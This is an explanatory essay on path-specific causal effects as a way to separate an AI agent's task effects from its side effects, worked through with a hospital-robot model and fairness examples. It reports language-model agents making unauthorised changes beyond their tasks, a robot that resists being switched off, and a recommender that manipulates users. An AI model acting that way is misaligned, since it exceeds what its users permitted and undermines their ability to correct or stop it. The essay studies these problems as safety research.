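# Path-specific causal effects as a way to separate an AI agent's intended consequences from its side effects

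## The problem, and the causal models used to state it

A path-specific causal effect is the part of an action's influence on an outcome that travels along chosen chains of cause and effect. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how a cause works through intermediate steps. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug may therefore affect the disease by more than one route, and mediation analysis is meant to measure the effect along each route separately.

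Researchers in AI safety have applied path-specific effects to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by taking actions. An agent usually changes more than its task requires. If some causal paths from its action to the outcome belong to the task and others do not, researchers might define a side effect as the effect along the others.

### An agent that does more than its task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large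 environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent maximizing it can cause a large disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

Software agents show the same failure today. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on the same 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had an explicit set of changes that the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket for that outage.

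Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks that had no real goal to fail. On the 156 clear tasks, the share was 4.1%. Success rates also predict little about collateral damage. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused collateral damage in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

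A list of permitted changes works well here because each change is a separate operation. The reply is one operation and the ticket comment is another, so a checker can subtract the permitted operations from the ones the agent performed. Physical actions can rarely be separated this way. A single action can both accomplish the task and cause damage, and some of the damage may result from accomplishing the task.

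One remedy is to penalise the agent for any change it makes to the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with two examples. One agent breaks a vase by taking the shortest path to its destination, and another breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, so a measure of how much the world has changed counts both, although only the omelette required breaking anything.

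To separate the two cases, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a scaled penalty from the reward and choose the scale so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from a shortcut but not the large gain from an omelette. This works only if the gains and the penalty have the right relative sizes. If the reward for speed is raised far enough, the agent breaks the vase again, even though the task still doesn't require it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes the related criticism that measures of deviation from a baseline leave out human preferences and may penalise all side effects.

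### Two senses of "intended"

Most people would call the broken eggs intended and the broken vase unintended. But "intended" has two senses, and a consequence can be intended in one sense and not in the other.

In the task-setter's sense, an effect is intended if the person who set the task wanted it. Amodei and colleagues use this sense when they define an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition does not depend on what goes on inside the agent.

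An agent intends an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, but if he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

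Intention in the agent's sense covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. It intends all of these steps, since it would skip any step that would happen anyway. Lawyers call this direct intent. They also recognise a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Alice's car would fall under indirect intent.

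Moral philosophers have long treated the difference between a means and a side effect as morally important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The entry traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence.

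An effect can be intended in either sense without being intended in the other. The coffee robot intends to stay switched on, but its owner may not want it to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation system that manipulates its users into having more predictable preferences, which achieves what the designers asked for but not what they intended. Conversely, the paper notes that an agent with no incentive to influence part of its environment may still affect it systematically while pursuing something else. When somebody labels a pathway as part of the task, they are using the task-setter's sense.

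### A hospital robot in five equations

Suppose a hospital robot has to bring medicine to a patient. It plans to prop open a fire door and drive through, making some noise in the corridor. The medicine helps the patient and also makes the patient drowsy. Five equations describe the case, and each variable except W is 1 if its event happens and 0 otherwise.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Robot idle | Robot acts |
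|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | robot carries out its plan | (the robot's choice) | 0 | 1 |
| D | fire door propped open | D = A | 0 | 1 |
| N | noise in the corridor | N = A | 0 | 1 |
| G | medicine delivered | G = D | 0 | 1 |
| R | patient drowsy from the medicine | R = G | 0 | 1 |
| W | ward welfare | W = 10G − R − 3D − 2N | 0 | 4 |

The weights in the last equation are assumed. They make the benefit of the medicine ten times as large as the harm from the drowsiness, the risk from the open door three times as large as that harm, and the noise twice as large.

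A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value from its direct causes and random noise, though the robot's equations leave out the noise for simplicity. The equations run only from cause to effect, so G = D means that opening the door leads to the delivery, not that a delivery would open the door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, the method goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

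A causal graph is a picture of the same model. It has one point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the robot's graph, arrows run from A to D and to N, from D to G, and from G to R. Four more arrows run into W, one each from D, N, G and R. A pathway is a chain of arrows from the action to the outcome, and a variable that lies on one between the two is a mediator. Four pathways lead from A to W:

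- A → N → W, through the noise;
- A → D → W, through the open door itself;
- A → D → G → W, through the door and then the medicine;
- A → D → G → R → W, through the door, the medicine and then the drowsiness.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. There is no arrow from N to R, so the noise does not keep the patient awake. There is also no direct arrow from A to G, so the robot cannot deliver the medicine with the door shut, though a hospital with a second corridor would need a different model.

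### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard rule, which replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. An intervention that sets G to 1 is written do(G = 1).

Suppose the robot stays idle and a nurse brings the medicine by hand. This replaces the equation G = D with G = 1, while D and N remain 0. The patient becomes drowsy, so R = 1, and ward welfare is 10 − 1 = 9. Someone who only learns that the medicine has arrived should instead infer a welfare of 4, because in the unaltered model it arrives only when the robot has acted. Records of past deliveries would also give 4, and getting 9 requires the causal model or an actual trial with a nurse.

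A counterfactual describes what would have happened on one occasion if something had been different. Suppose the wedge under the fire door slips in one run out of ten. On a run when it slips, the robot makes its noise, the door swings shut and no medicine arrives, so W is −2. If the robot had stayed idle on that occasion, W would have been 0. Pearl writes Y<sub>x</sub>(u) for the value that an outcome Y would take in situation u if X were set to x. The situation u, here the slipping wedge, is the same in both halves of the comparison. Nobody observes both halves, because the robot either ran that morning or did not.

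### The total effect and the reference action

The total effect is the change in an outcome, through all pathways, when the action taken replaces a reference action. In Pearl's notation it is E(Y<sub>x</sub>) − E(Y<sub>x*</sub>), where x* is the reference action and E is the average over situations. For the robot, with idleness as the reference, the total effect on W is 4 − 0 = 4. With the slipping wedge it would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4. An experimenter can estimate the total effect without knowing the graph, by running the robot on randomly chosen days and comparing average welfare on those days with average welfare on the others.

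The robot's total effect depends on the reference, even when its behavior does not change. If the hospital would otherwise send the nurse, the reference welfare is 9 and the total effect is −5. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) makes the general point that good and bad are meaningful only relative to some standard of comparison.

Doing nothing is the most common reference, but Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box is far from passive if it suddenly stops. Another option is to compare the world with its state when the agent started, but this penalizes the agent for changes that others make. Krakovna and colleagues found that such a penalty leads an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

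Comparing the agent's actions with being idle from the latest step onward has a different flaw. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an agent that leaves a house to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the comparison is instead with never having left the house, the broken vase still counts as a side effect. The hospital's fire door should be treated the same way, so "idle" means that the robot never starts its plan.

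The reference is a default, and using it does not imply approval of its outcome. If the robot does nothing, the patient goes without medicine. Krakovna and colleagues do not count this bad outcome as a side effect of the robot's action, because the robot did not cause it.

Comparison with a reference also has a known philosophical weakness. Suppose a nurse would have brought the medicine at the same minute had the robot stayed idle. The robot then makes no difference to G, although it delivered the medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual account of what caused a particular event, and cases like this are one reason. The weakness matters less to a hospital deciding whether to run the robot, which wants to know what difference the robot makes.

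### Three positions a side effect can take

The robot's three unwelcome effects sit in different places in the graph.

The robot's action causes noise, which lowers ward welfare through a path that does not include the medicine. Setting N to 0 while the robot runs would raise W from 4 to 6, and the patient would still get the dose. Nobody wanted the noise, and a robot whose objective is delivery does not act in order to produce it.

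The open door is a means to the task. If someone shuts it while the robot runs, D, G and R all become 0, the noise remains, and W drops to −2. A robot that aims to deliver the medicine intends the open door in the agent's sense. The ward manager who ordered the medicine may never have thought about the door, or may have assumed that it would stay shut.

The drowsiness is a consequence of the task's success. The medicine causes it whoever carries it, as in the nurse's case, and the robot does not act in order to cause it. Ward and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die, and the surgery kills the patient. The surgeon intended the operation but not the death. It is harder to settle whether the drowsiness is part of the task, because the doctor who prescribed the medicine presumably knew about it and accepted it.

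The total effect does not reflect these differences. A robot that needed no door, made no noise and brought a weaker medicine worth 5 that caused the same drowsiness would also score 4. Can the 4 be divided into a part that belongs to the task and a part made up of side effects?

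## How an effect is measured along chosen pathways

To divide the robot's total effect of 4 among its pathways, we need to know what each pathway would contribute if the others had no effect. An experimenter can often block a pathway by holding one of its variables fixed. This works for only some of the robot's pathways, which led researchers to look for a different definition of a pathway's effect.

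### Holding a variable still

To measure the effect of the noise alone, the hospital staff can lock the fire door, so that D, G and R all stay 0, and still send the robot. Ward welfare then falls from 0 to −2. If they instead hold the door open throughout, D, G and R are 1 with or without the robot, since in this model the medicine arrives whenever the door is open. Sending the robot then lowers welfare from 6 to 4, again a drop of 2.

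Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. Write a for the action taken, a* for the reference action, and Y(a, m) for the outcome when the action is a and an experimenter has set the mediator M to the value m. The controlled direct effect is

CDE(m) = E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a*, m)].

A "direct" effect is one that does not pass through M. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, points out that what counts as direct depends on the model. The robot's graph has no arrow from A to W, so the direct effect found by locking the door is the effect through the noise, N. If the hospital had left N out of its model, the graph would have shown the same −2 effect as an arrow from A to W.

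The controlled direct effect can depend heavily on the chosen value m. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no effect if the experimenter holds his aspirin at zero, but it cures him if the experimenter holds it at a normal dose. Each aspirin dose has its own controlled direct effect, and someone has to decide which one is relevant.

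Holding variables fixed cannot isolate the effect along some of the robot's pathways, such as the one through the medicine, A → D → G → W. Holding N at 0 removes the noise, and holding R at 0 removes the drowsiness. Sending the robot then raises welfare from 0 to 7, but this change combines the benefit of the medicine with the risk from the open door. The risk reaches W directly along the arrow D → W, with no variable in between to hold fixed. Holding the door shut would remove the risk, but it would also stop the medicine from arriving.

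Pearl makes the general point that holding variables constant cannot stop an effect from travelling along a direct arrow. Naimi et al. (2014) call controlled indirect effects "notably difficult to conceptualize". They note that when the two causes do not interact, researchers define the controlled indirect effect as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. For the effect through the door, this gives 4 − (−2) = 6.

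A modeller could also add a variable in the middle of the arrow, such as the ward's exposure to smoke, and hold it fixed. Weinberger agrees that indirect effects pose no special difficulty if every other pathway has a mediator on it. But the modeller needs a new variable for each arrow, and some may be hard to measure. Pearl considered this way of modelling unnatural and wanted a definition that would work with variables people can measure directly.

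### Natural direct and indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, supplied the main idea. Instead of picking a value for the mediator, they left it at whatever value it would have had under the reference action. They called the result the pure direct effect. Pearl adopted the definition in a paper that first appeared in 2001, and changed the name to the natural direct effect:

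NDE = E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*)].

The first term, Y(a, M(a*)), is the outcome if the action is a but the mediator has the value M(a*), which it would take under the reference action a*. In the aspirin example, the patient gets the drug and exactly as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. Pearl's patient would have taken none, so his natural direct effect is zero.

The natural indirect effect swaps the roles:

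NIE = E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a*)].

Here the doctor withholds the drug and gives the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken if he had been on it. Any change in his condition must come from the extra aspirin, because he never received the drug. This gets around the missing variable. The action stays at its reference value, so no change passes along the direct arrow and nobody needs to block it.

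When patients differ, the calculation uses each patient's own mediator value. Weinberger stresses that the average is not enough, because two populations that take the same amount of aspirin on average may have different direct effects. Both formulas also combine what happens to a patient on the drug with what happens to the same patient off it. A causal model defines that quantity, but it may not be possible to estimate it from data.

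In the robot example, the door is the mediator. The natural direct effect is −2, the result if the robot acts but the door stays shut, as it would have if the robot had stayed idle. The natural indirect effect is 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, the result if the robot stays idle but the door is open anyway.

Robins and Greenland also defined an indirect effect as the difference between the outcome under the action and the outcome when the action goes ahead but the mediator stays at its reference value, or E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a*))]. Some teaching material, such as *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, also calls this quantity the "natural indirect effect", so a reader has to check which formula an author means. Weinberger calls Pearl's version sufficient and this one necessary. Pearl's version starts from an idle robot and adds one influence, while the necessary version starts from an acting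 robot and removes one. For the door, the necessary version gives 4 − (−2) = 6, the same as Pearl's version, because the robot's pathways do not interact.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes another way to understand a mediator that "remained unchanged". It is a direct effect that Robins considered in 1986, defined only for cases where the action would not have changed the mediator. If the robot's wedge slips in one run out of ten, the door is shut on those runs whether the robot sets out or not, and the effect is −2. On the other runs the robot does change the door, so the effect is undefined. The measure is therefore poorly suited to judging an agent whose plan works by changing the mediator.

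### What switching off a pathway means in practice

In Pearl's drug example, the natural direct effect measures how well the drug would still work if the manufacturer reformulated it so that it no longer caused headaches. Patients would still get headaches for other reasons, and each would still take some amount of aspirin. A controlled direct effect would assign everybody the same dose of aspirin, which is not how patients would behave. Setting "headache" to zero in the model is also wrong, because the new drug does not cure headaches from other causes.

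The manufacturer is removing the link between the drug and the headache, so each patient takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without the drug. The benefit of the new drug is therefore the natural direct effect of the old one.

Pearl's other example is a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The decision affects the firm's profits directly and also by provoking the competitor. If the competitor never finds out, it will behave as it would have without the decision, so the firm should calculate the natural direct effect. The firm could also bluff by letting the competitor believe that the firm has made the decision while secretly telling its own staff to ignore it. The bluff's effect on profits is the natural indirect effect, since the competitor reacts to a decision that the firm has not carried out.

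Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, examine a similar example about cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke do not affect blood pressure. A nicotine-free cigarette would then switch off the pathway through blood pressure. Robins and Richardson observe that this example depends on a manufacturer being able to separate the nicotine from everything else in a cigarette. They recommend looking for such separable components, partly because doing so helps researchers see when the idea of switching off a pathway is implausible.

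In the robot's case the components are easy to imagine:

- Rubber wheels would switch off A → N, and the robot would still open the door.
- A smoke curtain that drops behind the robot would switch off D → W, because the door could stand open without putting the ward at risk.
- A medicine that does not sedate would switch off G → R.

Each remedy changes how one variable responds to another. None of them sets a variable to a constant.

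### Pearl's procedure for any set of pathways

The natural indirect effect through the door was 6, and this still lumps together the medicine, the drowsiness and the open door itself. Pearl's general definition can separate them. His procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the arrows that make up the pathways of interest.
2. Work out the value of every variable under the reference action, in the original model.
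3. Rewrite each equation. Along a chosen arrow, the equation goes on receiving the current value of the cause. Along any other arrow, it receives the cause's reference value from step 2.
4. In the altered model, replace the reference action with the action taken. The change in the outcome is the path-specific effect.

Suppose variable i has the equation f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>, u), where pa<sub>i</sub> stands for the values of its direct causes and u for the background noise. Let g be the set of chosen arrows and ḡ the set of all other arrows. Pearl replaces the equation with f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>(g), pa*<sub>i</sub>(ḡ), u), where the star marks values under the reference action. The noise u is the same throughout.

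Step 3 allows a variable to have one value for one of its effects and a different value for another. For example, the robot's pathway through the medicine is A → D → G → W, and the reference is the idle robot. The equations for D and G are unchanged, so both variables become 1 when the robot acts. The arrow from A to N is not on the pathway, so N stays 0. The arrow from G to R is not on it either, so the equation for R uses G's reference value of 0, which keeps the patient awake. The welfare equation uses the new value of G and the reference values of D, N and R, so welfare goes from 0 to 10.

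The calculation therefore treats the door as open for the delivery and shut for the ward's safety. No single run of the robot could produce this combination. Fixing D would give it one value for both purposes, which is why the earlier attempt stopped at 7.

The other three pathways work the same way. The table gives the inputs to the welfare equation in each case and the resulting change in W.

| Chosen pathway | G | R | D | N | Effect on W |
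|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → D → G → W (medicine) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| A → D → G → R → W (drowsiness) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A → D → W (open door) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| A → N → W (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| All four together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +4 |

The procedure also works for several pathways at once. Choosing the medicine and drowsiness pathways together gives an effect of 9. This matches the earlier case in which a nurse brings the medicine by hand while the robot stays idle, because her visit changes only G and R.

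The robot's equations are linear, meaning each cause adds a fixed amount to its effect regardless of the other causes. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (2026) proves that, in linear models with a single layer of mediators, the effect through a mediator is the coefficient on the arrow into it multiplied by the coefficient on the arrow out of it. For longer chains, the effect is the product of all the coefficients along the chain. The effect through drowsiness is therefore 1 × 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, and the effect through the open door is 1 × (−3) = −3.

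Linearity is also why the four values sum to 4. Pearl shows that in linear models, direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because undoing an action changes the outcome by the same amount as taking it, in the opposite direction. When pathways interact, the separate effects may not sum to the total, and *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) adds that the total can then be divided in more than one valid way.

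The pathway values contain information that the total does not. Weinberger's main example is the birth-control pill, which can cause thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The two influences may cancel, so that women who take the pill get thrombosis no more often than women who do not. Similarly, if the medicine on the ward were worth 6 instead of 10, the robot's total effect would be 6 − 1 − 3 − 2 = 0. That is the same total as for a robot that never moved, although the door would still be open, the corridor noisy and the patient drowsy.

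### How the reference action changes the figures

Every figure in the table is a change from what happens when the robot is idle and nobody else brings the medicine. Suppose instead that the hospital has a nurse who brings it if the robot stays idle or sets out and fails. She walks through the fire door and lets it close behind her. The patient now gets the medicine whatever the robot does, so the equation for G becomes G = 1 and the arrow from D to G disappears.

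The robot's effects through the medicine and through the drowsiness are now both 0. The open door and the noise still contribute −3 and −2, because the nurse causes neither. The total is the −5 found earlier.

The harm from the door and the noise also depends on the reference. If the staff prop the same door open and push a rattling trolley down the corridor every morning, with or without the robot, then the robot changes nothing on the ward.

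| Pathway | No delivery without the robot | Nurse delivers, door closes behind her | Nurse delivers, door propped open, noisy trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drowsiness | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open door | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Noise | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | −5 | 0 |

The robot behaves identically in all three columns and ward welfare ends at 4 in each, so only the alternative differs. Adding the nurse also changes the original five-equation model, and her role has to be specified with care. If she came only on days when the hospital did not send the robot, she would not make up for the robot's failures, and the pathways would interact.

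The right alternative depends on the question. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been under a default action. It suggests comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a doctor's negligent decision with standard clinical policy. A hospital should compare the robot with no delivery if it has no other means of delivery, and with its nurse if it is thinking of replacing the nurse. Weinberger takes no position on whether treating one value as the default is only a convenience or reflects something deeper about causation.

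Richens and colleagues also split a total effect, but by occasion. They prove that an action's expected gain in welfare equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, where harm counts only the occasions on which the person ends up worse off than under the default. For the robot whose wedge slips in one run out of ten, with no nurse to help, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which gives the total effect of 3.4 found earlier.

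By this measure a successful run causes no harm, even though the open door and the noise make the ward worse off by 5 in that run, because the medicine outweighs them. Splitting the effect by pathway shows those losses. Richens and colleagues give a path-dependent version of their measure for more complicated situations.

### Choosing the outcome

A path-specific effect is an effect on a particular outcome, so someone has to choose the outcome before calculating the effect. If the hospital asks only about the patient's drowsiness, R, the only remaining pathway is A → D → G → R, and the noise doesn't affect the answer. If it asks only about fire safety, the robot's total effect is −3 and the medicine is irrelevant.

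Ward welfare combines these concerns by giving each one a weight. A fire officer might give an open fire door a weight of 8 instead of 3. The open door would then contribute −8, and the total effect would be 10 − 1 − 8 − 2 = −1, even though the robot, graph and reference action are the same.

The analysis does not capture damage that the outcome leaves out. If the robot scratches the door frame and the welfare equation has no term for scratches, there is no pathway from the scratch to W, and all four pathway values stay the same. Path-specific effects can separate only the consequences that somebody has already written into the model.

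The effect on some outcomes also can't be divided among pathways. Suppose a safety inspector takes the open door, D, as the outcome and asks how much of it was a side effect. Only one pathway leads from the action to D, the single arrow A → D, and the effect along it is 1. The pathways divide only after D, where one arrow goes to G and another to W, so the same opening both lets the medicine through and puts the ward at risk. The inspector can measure how much of the door's effect on ward welfare comes from the fire risk and how much from the delivery, but can't split the opening of the door itself between them.

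## Deciding which pathways belong to the task

The hospital gets four figures for its robot from Pearl's procedure: +10 through the medicine, −1 through the drowsiness, −3 through the open door and −2 through the noise. The procedure does not identify which of these are side effects, so somebody has to label each pathway as a task pathway, which belongs to the assigned task, or a side pathway, which does not. Because the robot's pathways do not interact, its side-effect total is the sum of the figures for the side pathways.

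### Four rules for the same robot

The simplest rule counts every pathway through the goal variable as part of the task. The robot's goal is the delivery, G, and the medicine and drowsiness pathways both run through it, so the task's own effect is 9. The open door and the noise affect ward welfare without passing through G, so the side effects total −5. The rule's weakness is that it counts any harm caused by achieving the goal as part of the task, such as an allergic reaction to the medicine.

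A stricter rule counts a pathway as part of the task only if the robot needs it to reach its goal. Suppose the goal is for the patient to benefit from the medicine. The patient would still benefit if rubber wheels, a smoke curtain and a non-sedating medicine switched off the other three pathways, so the robot needs none of them. Only A → D → G → W is left as the task, and the side effects total −6.

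The hospital gets a different answer if it asks which events the delivery requires instead of which pathways. The robot cannot deliver anything without opening the door, and someone who accepts a necessary event may also accept whatever follows from it. The fire risk follows from the open door, and the drowsiness follows from the delivery. That leaves only the noise as a side effect, for a total of −2.

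| What the hospital accepts as part of the task | Task effect | Side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine's benefit only | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Everything that follows from the delivery | +9 | −5 | +4 |
| Everything that follows from the delivery or from the means it requires | +6 | −2 | +4 |

The robot's action, the model and the reference action are the same under all three labellings, but the side-effect totals differ. No experiment could show which total is right, because people who disagree about the labels can agree on every measurement. A hospital that refuses any plan with side effects worse than −4 would send the robot under the last labelling but not under the other two.

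A third rule accepts every pathway except those through listed variables. Farquhar and colleagues use such a list, made up of the parts of the environment that they call delicate. If the hospital lists only the noise, the side effects total −2, and if it adds the drowsiness, they total −3. But it cannot usefully list the door, D, because the medicine pathway also runs through D, and protecting it would leave the robot with no task pathway. To guard against the smoke, the hospital would have to add a variable for the ward's exposure to smoke, between D and W, and protect that instead.

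Finally, the hospital could accept whatever the person in charge would permit. This comes closest to the task-setter's sense of "intended", but it depends on whom the hospital asks. The doctor accepted the drowsiness by prescribing the medicine. The ward manager might accept the open door while a nurse is at the desk, and the fire officer might never accept it. A manager might also allow the door to stand open for a minute but not for an hour, and a yes-or-no label on D → W cannot record the difference. A manager who never thought about the door has neither permitted nor forbidden leaving it open.

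### How the graph limits the labels

Each label applies to a pathway in a causal graph, and the modeller who draws the graph decides which pathways it contains. The modeller can remove any mediator and connect its causes directly to its effects without changing the predicted effect of the robot's action on ward welfare.

If the hospital leaves the drowsiness out of the graph, the arrow from G to W carries 10 − 1 = 9. The strictest rule then gives side effects of −5 instead of −6, because the drowsiness is counted as part of the medicine's benefit. If the hospital also leaves out the door and the noise, the graph has one pathway through the delivery, worth 9, and a single arrow from A to W, worth −5. The hospital can then no longer accept the open door and reject the noise, so no labelling gives a side-effect total of −2. If the graph is just one arrow from A to W, that arrow carries the whole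 effect of 4, and the hospital must call all of it the task or all of it a side effect.

Adding variables can split a pathway that everybody had accepted. The medicine's effect of 10 might consist of 13 from pain relief and −3 from nausea. Once nausea is a separate variable in the graph, the single good pathway becomes a good one and a bad one. Under the strictest rule, the side effects are then −9.

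All of these graphs predict a welfare of 4 if the robot acts and 0 if it stays idle, so none of them is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables as one obstacle to using path-specific effects in practice, because in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". A company selling the robot would have a reason to prefer the graph that leaves out drowsiness.

The graph is detailed enough when no arrow combines effects that the labeller would treat differently. The hospital needs a separate variable for nausea only if somebody might accept the pain relief but object to the nausea. The modeller therefore needs to know what the labeller considers acceptable before finishing the graph, so the graph cannot be neutral about values.

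### Harm along an arrow that nobody labelled

A graph also leaves out pathways that nobody thought of. Suppose the robot has a second plan that avoids the fire door and the corridor by taking a lift, which it holds for ten minutes. As a result, another patient on the ward misses a scan, which lowers ward welfare by 7. The first patient gets the medicine and becomes drowsy, so welfare ends at 10 − 1 − 7 = 2.

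The hospital's graph doesn't include the lift, so the lift plan has a predicted welfare of 9, with no open door and no noise, while the original plan has 4. A robot that picks the plan with the higher predicted score will take the lift, although the ward would be better off with the original plan. This can happen without the robot aiming at harm, because any search for high scores will tend to favour plans whose harms are missing from the graph.

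How much this matters depends on whether the hospital lists what it forbids or what it permits. If it forbids the open door and the noise and accepts everything else, the lift plan has side effects of 0. If it permits only the two pathways through the delivery, it can measure ward welfare after a trial run and subtract the permitted effect. That gives 2 − 9 = −7, so the harm from the missed scan is counted even though nobody had thought about lifts. This works only if staff measure welfare on the ward, because a figure calculated from the same incomplete model would leave out the missed scan again.

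A list of permitted pathways does not catch harm that occurs along one of them. Suppose the robot delivers a double dose, which relieves the pain no better but makes the patient so drowsy that the harm rises from 1 to 6. If the hospital has permitted the drowsiness pathway, the side-effect total does not change.

### Permitted and forbidden pathways in fairness research

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have the most practice at labelling pathways. In their problem, a protected attribute such as gender or race takes the place of the robot's action, and a decision about a person, such as college admission, takes the place of ward welfare. Someone has to label each pathway from the attribute to the decision as legitimate or discriminatory.

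The analogy has one weak point, which makes the robot's case easier. A hospital can send the robot or leave it idle, but nobody can assign an applicant a different race. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, note that researchers sometimes get around this by changing what the decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

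US employment law already contains a rough version of the labels. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) explains that the doctrine of disparate treatment prohibits using the protected attribute itself, which lawyers and statisticians commonly connect with direct effects. The doctrine of disparate impact covers indirect effects, where a practice looks neutral but harms a protected group. Under the business necessity defence, an employer may still use a characteristic correlated with the attribute if the business needs it. In causal terms, this defence permits a pathway that would otherwise be discriminatory.

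#### Labelling variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two opposite starting points. Under the skeptic viewpoint, every pathway from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one that the attribute influences in a way "we accept as non-discriminatory". Under the benevolent viewpoint, every pathway is fine unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or a visual feature, that should not affect the decision. The skeptic viewpoint corresponds to the hospital's list of what it permits, and the benevolent viewpoint to its list of what it forbids.

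In both viewpoints, the labels apply to variables instead of pathways. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it tedious to judge every pathway separately. With ten mediators and every possible arrow between them, there are 1,024 pathways to judge but only ten variables.

The shortcut loses some precision. In the robot example, the side effects total −5 if the delivery is a resolving variable and −2 if the door is. No choice of resolving variables gives −6, the total for a hospital that accepts the medicine's benefit but objects to the drowsiness, because every variable on the medicine pathway is also on the drowsiness pathway. That hospital has to label pathways instead.

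The benevolent viewpoint also needs an agreed idea of what a proxy is. According to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but it has no single clear definition. Some definitions depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

#### One admissions record, two verdicts

Kilbertus and colleagues discuss the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Once researchers adjusted for department, women's chances were slightly better than men's.

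These figures are invented but follow the same pattern. A university has two departments, and 400 women and 400 men with equal qualifications apply.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the less selective department | 100 | 300 |
| Admitted there | 62 (62%) | 180 (60%) |
| Applied to the more selective department | 300 | 100 |
| Admitted there | 66 (22%) | 20 (20%) |
| Admitted overall | 128 (32%) | 200 (50%) |

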